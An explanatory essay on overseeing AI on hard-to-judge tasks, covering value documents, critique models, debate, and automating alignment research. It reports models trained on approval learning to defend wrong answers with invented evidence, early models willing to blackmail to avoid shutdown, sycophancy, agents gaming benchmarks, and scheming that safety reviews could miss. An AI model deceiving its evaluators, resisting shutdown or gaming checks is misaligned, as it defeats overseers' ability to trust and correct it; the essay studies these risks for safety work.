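AI companies also write down the values they want their models to have. Edelman and colleagues doubt that ordinary text is enough. In their example, an assistant is told only to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. Any of these could count as helpful. A rule against giving exam answers would settle this case, but the company would need another rule for the next one.

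Another option is for the document to give the reason for the rule, which is to protect the student's learning and the fairness of the exam. A model can then infer that explaining an idea or going through last year's paper may be fine. Readers who think the rule is wrong can also examine the reason behind it.

Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company writes that it generally prefers to develop a model's values and judgement rather than impose strict rules, and that it explains the rules it does set, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule could also teach it broader, unwanted lessons. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead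 of the user's needs.

OpenAI's Model Spec has moved in the same direction. The version described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gave default guidance on tone and formatting, including the use of bullet points. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still called the Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company kept firm boundaries but dropped much of the detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

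This flexibility makes a model's compliance harder to check. A grader can easily see whether an answer recommends a doctor, but has to use judgement to decide whether it shows care. However, a model can pass the easy check without becoming safer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their policy learned to add medical disclaimers while its safety rating fell slightly. Stating a value also doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

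These projects provide little direct evidence that explanations improve a model's behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues published a conversation in which one of them played a parent whose child refused to take Ritalin. GPT-4 found a suitable values card at each turn and gave more specific answers than Claude 2.1 did using principles from its constitution. But this was a single conversation between an author and a prompted model, and the comparison used two different models. OpenAI said in October that it was still exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

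A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same rules, give only one of them the reasons, and compare their behaviour in cases that no rule covers. People would judge which copy behaved better. They would need to do so without seeing the document, so that the test does not simply reward the copy that learned the company's reasons.

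## Criticism of outputs, by people and by models

People can also write down what is wrong with a single output. Suppose a language model plans an experiment to test whether a new system prompt makes an assistant franker about weak business plans. The assistant will comment on 200 business plans under the new prompt, and a second model will score each comment for frankness. A reviewer gives the experiment four out of ten. That number doesn't show what to change, and an experiment with a different fault could get the same mark.

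The reviewer could instead write that the experiment collects comments only under the new prompt, so nobody could tell whether the prompt made a difference, and that it should also collect them under the old one. This critique identifies the fault, explains why it matters and proposes a fix. It is also easier to check than a score, because anyone can read the plan and see whether it includes comments under the old prompt.

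### Three uses for one critique

Developers can use the critique to train the model that wrote the plan:

1. The model receives its plan and the critique, and writes several revisions.
2. A scorer picks the revision that best deals with the critique.
3. Developers train the model to produce that revision from the original request alone, so that its next first draft is more likely to include a comparison.

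The same critique can help a person who has to judge the plan:

1. A funder reads the plan and would give it seven out of ten.
2. A critic, here a second model, points out the missing comparison.
3. The funder checks the plan, agrees and lowers the mark to three. Developers then use the corrected mark as a label.

Critiques can also reveal criteria that nobody had written down:

1. Developers collect critiques of many plans and notice that reviewers keep asking for comparisons, which the rubric doesn't mention.
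2. They add a criterion that a plan must test the new treatment and the existing one under the same conditions.
3. They check the new marks against experts' marks, then apply the criterion to every plan.

Depending on how it is used, a mistaken critique teaches the model a bad revision, misleads a judge who doesn't check it, or becomes a rule that penalises good plans.

### Learning from written feedback

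In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) trained a model on revisions guided by written feedback. They paid annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 model-written summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one that seemed to incorporate the feedback best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Human evaluators compared different kinds of revision with the original summaries.

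| Kind of revision | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Written with the feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Written with the feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Much of the improvement came from asking the model to try again. Showing the model the feedback added 4.5 points to the preference rate, about one and a half standard errors, but clearly made it more likely to fix the main shortcoming. The evaluators may also have favored longer revisions. In a separate comparison against a randomly chosen revision, the longest revision won 65% of the time, while the one the model picked won 56% of the time.

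After training, the model produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate for a model trained directly on human-written summaries was 28.9%, so the two methods were about equally good. When Scheurer and colleagues also used a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries, the first model's rate rose to 50.8%. Written feedback and comparisons therefore seem to contain different information.

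Later methods often combine critiques with numerical rewards. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes systems that learn both from a model's first responses and from its successful revisions. A formal check makes it easy to tell which revisions succeeded. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give a model written feedback on its failed attempts and reward it for progress that a verifier confirms.

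*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks with and without a formal check. For instructions that code can check, it turns the result into a written comment. For other tasks, the feedback comes from a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment. If that assessment is wrong, training can reinforce a revision that makes the answer worse.

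Models also tend to accept criticism whether or not it is right. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong, and defer to a person who is mistaken. An observer can't tell this apart from a real correction. If a reviewer wrongly objected that 200 business plans were too few, the model might double the number, and training on that revision would teach it to plan wasteful experiments. Developers could measure this by including deliberately mistaken critiques and counting how often the model accepts them.

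### Finding flaws that people miss

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI studied critiques as an aid to human judges. They trained models both to summarise particular aspects of a text and to criticise such summaries. They also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record the flaw. Other people then listed every fault they could find, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques to accept, edit or ignore.

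People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with this help and 27% without it. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, so having more critiques to choose from does not seem to have led people to accept bad ones. On summaries written by a model, help also lowered the average quality rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The evidence that the critiques revealed unanticipated faults was weaker. People found 0.24 valid and unexpected faults per summary with help and 0.18 without, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions from a summary. Criteria based on such critiques would mostly require more content, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics weighted this way produced long, rambling answers.

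Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. Their results suggest that models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A judge therefore can't treat a critic's failure to report a flaw as evidence that an answer is sound.

### CriticGPT and invented faults

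Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used its scores as the reward for training a GPT-4 model, which they called CriticGPT.

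The planted bugs gave contractors a known fault to look for, and contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. Someone could use the same method for research plans, for example by deleting a good plan's comparison with the old prompt. But this would only train the critic on faults people already know how to plant.

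CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on a typical piece of code. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial complaints. The two tendencies are linked, because a critique with more comments is more likely to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

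$$r + \lambda h$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique singles out, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique singles out two passages and scores 1.0, and another singles out five and scores 0.4. The first has the higher total with a bonus of 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the second does with a bonus of 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

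Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT did. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so the team was good at removing false alarms but not at finding faults that CriticGPT had missed.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors checked the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed answers previously rated flawless without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but its reports still helped identify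 answers worth rechecking.

More recent work suggests that a critic can find more faults without also inventing more. OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and reported that it found more real faults and invented fewer when it could read the whole codebase and run code. A critic of research plans could search the literature, but it can't run the proposed experiment to check whether its objection holds.

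OpenAI uses the reviewer on all its internal code changes. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. That figure measures only approval, and Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of a model's help improve human judgement. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, it was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

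People were more accurate than the fact-checker only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, judging 71.3% of them correctly compared with its 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then showed new groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences.

Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, but no form of help that included the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict produced a significant gain. Raters who saw both the reasoning and the verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Quotations helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments had no measurable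 effect, perhaps because the raters ignored both.

The benefit of quotations disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, quotations made no significant difference, and showing raters the full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. Experience may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3% for the fact-checker combined with raters who saw quotations. Jain and colleagues compared this with the 89.3% from the first round, but more experienced raters later reached 90.3% without help.

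These results favour a critic that points to the relevant part of a research plan and leaves the grading to the judge. A quotation can settle whether a sentence is true, but a judge may need an argument to see why a missing comparison matters. That argument can also mislead the judge.

### Debate before a human judge

In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers, each can attack what the other wrote, and a judge decides between them. Supporters hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

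Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, covered ten less familiar scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often people were right before and after they saw the arguments.

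| Study | Form of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A lone adviser can talk many people out of a correct answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it after the adviser argued for a false one. In the debates, both sceptics and people with mainstream views became about seven points more accurate.

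The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' debates needs more caution. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, and initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that merely left every judge unsure would have raised accuracy to about 50%, and the final 57.6% is only a little higher.

Voting produced the best results in their study. Discussion between the judges after a debate did not improve their results (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Similarly, discussion among the TASTE researchers did not bring their opinions closer together overall. Models were less reliable judges than people in one respect, because debate did not consistently help them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

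Earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, found that debate helps when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. All the accuracy figures also depend on questions with known answers. If two debaters argued about whether a research question is worth asking, both could make sound points, and there would be no correct answer to measure the judge against.

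### Wrong answers that convince people

The main objection to all these methods is that training a model for human approval may teach it to make wrong answers convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. Both have known answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

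They trained models with three rewards: a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers, another fitted to general chatbot preferences, and a check of whether a program passed the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
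|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The models supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent as much time as before on the stories and slightly more on the programs, so they hadn't become careless.

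Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. In the story tasks, the reward model's input did not include the story. The model being trained received an extract so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. It could therefore still learn to write convincing answers, even though it had little chance of learning to write correct ones.

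They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. But the missing text can't be the whole explanation, because reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this study shows how strong the effect usually is.

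The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. But the flawed set-up resembles a hard-to-supervise task in that training can still reward whatever sounds right when neither the model nor its judges have the information to settle a question. This may happen with some evidence about an AI system's safety.

### Whether criticism withstands the same pressure

Saunders and colleagues came closest to testing criticism against persuasive wrong answers, because they used summaries that people had written to mislead. The critic's help made people much more likely to detect the planted flaws, but they still missed more than half of them. The writers also hadn't practised against the critic. A model in training would get that practice, since an answer earns a higher reward if the critic overlooks its flaws.

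Critic models are open to the same pressure. CriticGPT's reward came from predictions of which critiques people would prefer, so it could have learned to make convincing complaints about faults that don't exist. The planted bugs limited this, because contractors knew of at least one real fault, but they don't help when a critic reports an unplanted fault that people struggle to verify. According to Trębacz, OpenAI also uses the same model to write and review code, so the reviewer may overlook mistakes the writer tends to make.

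Letting the writer answer the critic may help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues had one model propose a solution, a second criticise it, the first reply, and a third judge. This led to less reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the judgements that people would otherwise make. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

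The most direct test would be to train one model on judgements from people working alone and another on judgements from people working with a critic, then have experts examine both models' answers without a time limit. McAleese and colleagues describe such a comparison as ideal but too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

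Criticism probably resists this pressure best when it makes a claim that the judge can check. If a critic writes that a plan has no comparison, the funder can look for one, however persuasive the rest of the plan is. The criticism that the question isn't worth asking gives the funder nothing similar to look for, so the funder has to rely on judgement that a persuasive plan could already have swayed.

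## Judging whether an AI system is safe when human judgement is flawed

While a persuasive but mistaken research plan may cost a funder some money, a safety assessment with the same flaw could lead an AI company to release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues examine how this could happen under a leading plan for making very capable AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of agents helps people assess the next, more capable one.

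Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues set aside cases in which agents sabotage the research or everyone knows that it has failed. They argue that honest agents could still produce an assessment that looks convincing and is badly wrong:

1. Nobody can directly measure how an advanced model would behave if it could do serious harm, so the assessment has to rely on proxies, and someone has to judge how much each proxy shows.
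2. The assessment also has to combine many findings whose errors may be correlated.
3. People make systematic mistakes at both tasks, so some errors will survive review, whether people or agents did the research.
4. Agents' errors will probably be harder to find than people's.
5. Developers can't safely wait for the model's release to reveal the errors.
6. Agents therefore have to do this work reliably the first time, and training on flawed human approval can't teach them to.

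The argument shows that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Physicists' belief in the aether shows that experts can agree on a mistake, but we can't estimate from one example how often they would do so about an AI system.

### Errors that survive review

Suppose a model tells the truth in all of 1,000 test conversations. Someone still has to judge how much that reveals about a model that can move money or run a laboratory. The model may be honest, or it may have recognised the tests. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models with a planted fault, to practise detecting it. If a method finds the planted fault, someone still has to judge whether it would find one that arose by accident.

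Training a model on human approval makes a review that finds no errors less informative. Suppose the model's research contains 100 errors of a kind that reviewers notice 90% of the time and 100 of a kind that they notice 10% of the time. If training removes every error that reviewers notice, 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain. The research now has half as many errors, but reviewers would catch only 18% of them, compared with 50% before.

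Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect hidden errors. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. If agents also design the metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that relies on it. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. This last reason is weaker than the others because strange mistakes can be easy to notice.

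### Three tests that miss the same fault

Suppose a company runs three safety tests, each of which misses a certain fault 10% of the time. If the tests err independently, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the time. If all their misses come from one shared flaw, they miss it together 10% of the time, so running three tests catches the fault no more often than running one.

Partial overlap also greatly increases the chance that all three tests miss the fault. If a shared flaw makes them all miss it 1% of the time, and their other misses are independent, the joint miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate for fully independent tests. If the shared flaw does this 5% of the time, the joint rate is about 5%.

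These differences affect the final judgement of whether the model is safe. Suppose the company initially puts the chance that its model has the fault at 20%, and models without the fault always pass. After three passes, the probability of a fault is 0.025% if the tests are independent and 2.4% if they share the flaw. If the company wrongly assumed the tests were independent, it would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 100, even if it knew each test's error rate exactly.

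Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of how models behave, the evidence in all of them may be unreliable. Such an assumption is easy to overlook when most of the field accepts it.

Checking tests for independence in pairs may not reveal that all of them tend to miss the same faults. Suppose three tests each miss a fault 10% of the time and every pair is independent, so any two both miss it 1% of the time. If the third test also misses the fault whenever the other two do, all three miss it 1% of the time. That is ten times the 0.1% expected if all three were independent.

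### Shared errors in current models

Josef Chen proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a larger group will all be wrong. He also gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, which is still above the prediction.

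Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/4.13). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

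Kohli gives a higher figure for human annotators, 5.8 effective votes. This seems to support the claim that AI research will contain more correlated errors than human research, but the comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. A mistake that most people share would therefore count as correct. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this kind of error, which no comparison with human opinion can detect.

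Using better models as reviewers may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors. A stronger reviewing model should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that the model under review also makes.

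### Why developers can't wait and see

Science has often recovered from collective mistakes because experiments eventually exposed them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains that alignment research may lack this protection because safe feedback tends to be indirect and direct feedback can be dangerous. In drug research, for example, petri dish tests harm nobody but may mislead researchers, who would learn more by giving the drug to patients but might kill them.

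Developers who want an AI system to make money can test it on a simulated trading account and then on a real one, learning at each step at a tolerable cost. They cannot use the same trial and error to make a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) safe, because they could not retrain a misaligned one after it had caused a catastrophe.

Weaker systems do give some direct feedback. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because users could see the problem and the company could still replace the model. Whether such lessons apply to much more capable systems depends on how gradually models change, which Griffin treats as one of the main points of disagreement.

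### From metrics to arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls the three kinds in the table "number-go-up", "normal science" and "conceptual research".

| Kind of research | Example | How people judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a metric | Making a model cheat less often on coding tests | See whether the number improved |
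| Ordinary empirical science | Experiments on how a model works internally | Check the design and the interpretation, then test new predictions |
| Conceptual work | A strategy for a danger that nobody can yet test | Think and argue about it |

Evaluation gets harder down the table because evaluators have fewer ways to discover that they are wrong. A metric gives a definite answer to a narrow question. Scientists may interpret an experiment differently, but rival interpretations usually predict different results in the next one. Mathematicians can rely on proof instead, so Carlsmith groups their work with ordinary science. In conceptual work, people argue and reach a view but never find out whether it is right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy and futurism, where people have made some progress but still disagree widely and persistently.

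A question can move up the table. For example, researchers could once discuss deceptive AI only in theory, but they can now test some of their ideas on real models. Carlsmith still thinks a safety assessment is always at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

He is still cautiously optimistic, because he thinks people can probably build an AI researcher as good as the best human experts mainly through empirical work, which people are fairly good at evaluating. Many of these AI researchers could then run experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues think empirical and conceptual work are harder to separate, because empirical work also involves many judgement calls. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and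 how to interpret what the model did.

### Leike's case for optimism

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Leike, who works at Anthropic, had worried that heavy reinforcement learning would make models deceptive. In some early tests, several models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added a modest amount of training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the behaviour fell to almost zero in the company's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Broader tests, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result, also showed large improvements during 2025.

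Leike also argues that alignment researchers only need to build an AI researcher about as good as they are and trustworthy enough to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Since alignment is their own field, they will be able to understand what it does. If it lacks research taste, they can have it try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate those many times.

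This is a good reason to expect progress on faults that people can recognise, but people can understand research and still misjudge it. The physicists who believed in the aether understood one another's papers but shared the same mistake. Replication removes chance errors, but not an assumption that every replication shares.

Leike describes the automated tests as very imperfect and says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending much of 2025 on them. He suspects that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that training a model to reason before sorting research pitches didn't help. Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time. But a quick decision can still determine whether months of work address the right question.

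### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, a project at Anthropic gave agents alignment research with measurable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts, each measured by several public benchmarks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

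A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score was the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 25%. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks got an overall score of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest.

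For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

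In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The project also shows how evidence can mislead when people look at each piece separately. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed this check. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, yet if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

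The agents' methods were often alike, too. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Opus 4.8 also checked the agents' code and later reviewed their work for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents re-running a method in the hope of a lucky score. The hidden benchmark provided a separate check on the results, but the 2.4% would not include any form of cheating that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise.

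These results support Leike's claim that agents can do useful work where success is measurable. They provide little evidence about the fuzzy parts, because people had already done those. People chose the failures, selected the benchmarks and inspected examples by hand to check that each benchmark measured what it should. These choices mattered, since methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. For similar reasons, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual work, and notes that it is often the hardest part of empirical research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new to have a benchmark.

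### Generalising from easier tasks

Developers can train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill transfers to one that is hard to supervise. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the hard task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since developers can check each prediction against the actual result. An agent that learns to predict these results well may come to understand what makes models honest or dishonest.

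The agent may also learn only what the existing tests measure. If a dishonest model can pass those tests, the agent could predict every result correctly and still design an experiment with the same weakness. To find out whether its skill at predicting results had transferred to designing experiments, someone would have to judge the new experiment, which people already couldn't do reliably.

Models write well, which some people take as a sign that training on checkable tasks improves performance on fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise, so models probably learned it from direct feedback. They think developers need either a theory that predicts when skills transfer or a better way to judge performance on the fuzzy tasks themselves.

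Carlsmith describes evaluating the process that produced a piece of work instead of the work itself. People do this when they trust a colleague's results partly because they know the colleague is trying to get things right. He suggests training an AI system to imitate a trusted researcher, then studying whether it still behaves like that researcher on unfamiliar problems. Experiments can test this when people know what the researcher would do.

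Finished research projects could provide such tests. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents problems that researchers solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. Developers could then test which of several easier training tasks improve performance on these problems. A training task that works on solved problems may not work on problems where experts are still wrong.

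### Splitting a judgement into parts

The alternative is to divide a judgement that people make badly into parts that they can make well. Debate works partly this way, because a judge may only have to settle the one point that the debaters' disagreement depends on. For a safety assessment, people could judge each experiment separately and then combine their verdicts.

The first difficulty is that some parts remain fuzzy. A judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a model with a planted fault is to a model that may have developed one naturally. If the judge gets this wrong, every assessment that relies on the experiment will contain the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting a task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online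 workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, no matter how small each worker's task was.

Putting the parts back together is also difficult, because the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities with correlated errors. Most existing methods assume that this step is simple, as it is when a conclusion follows logically from several claims. In the example of the three tests, a judge could evaluate every test perfectly and still get the overall risk wrong by a factor of nearly 100. A diagram of which findings depend on which assumptions would help only with the correlations that people know about.

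Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain the same lessons, because people could check a few studies much more carefully than thousands. Developers would score the new studies by how well a second agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But if the original papers shared a mistake, the studies that scored best would probably repeat it.

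They also propose measuring how much reviewers miss. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with help from other agents, would try to find them. Such exercises would show which review methods catch the most planted errors. They would be less informative about a false claim that both teams believe, since nobody would think to plant it.
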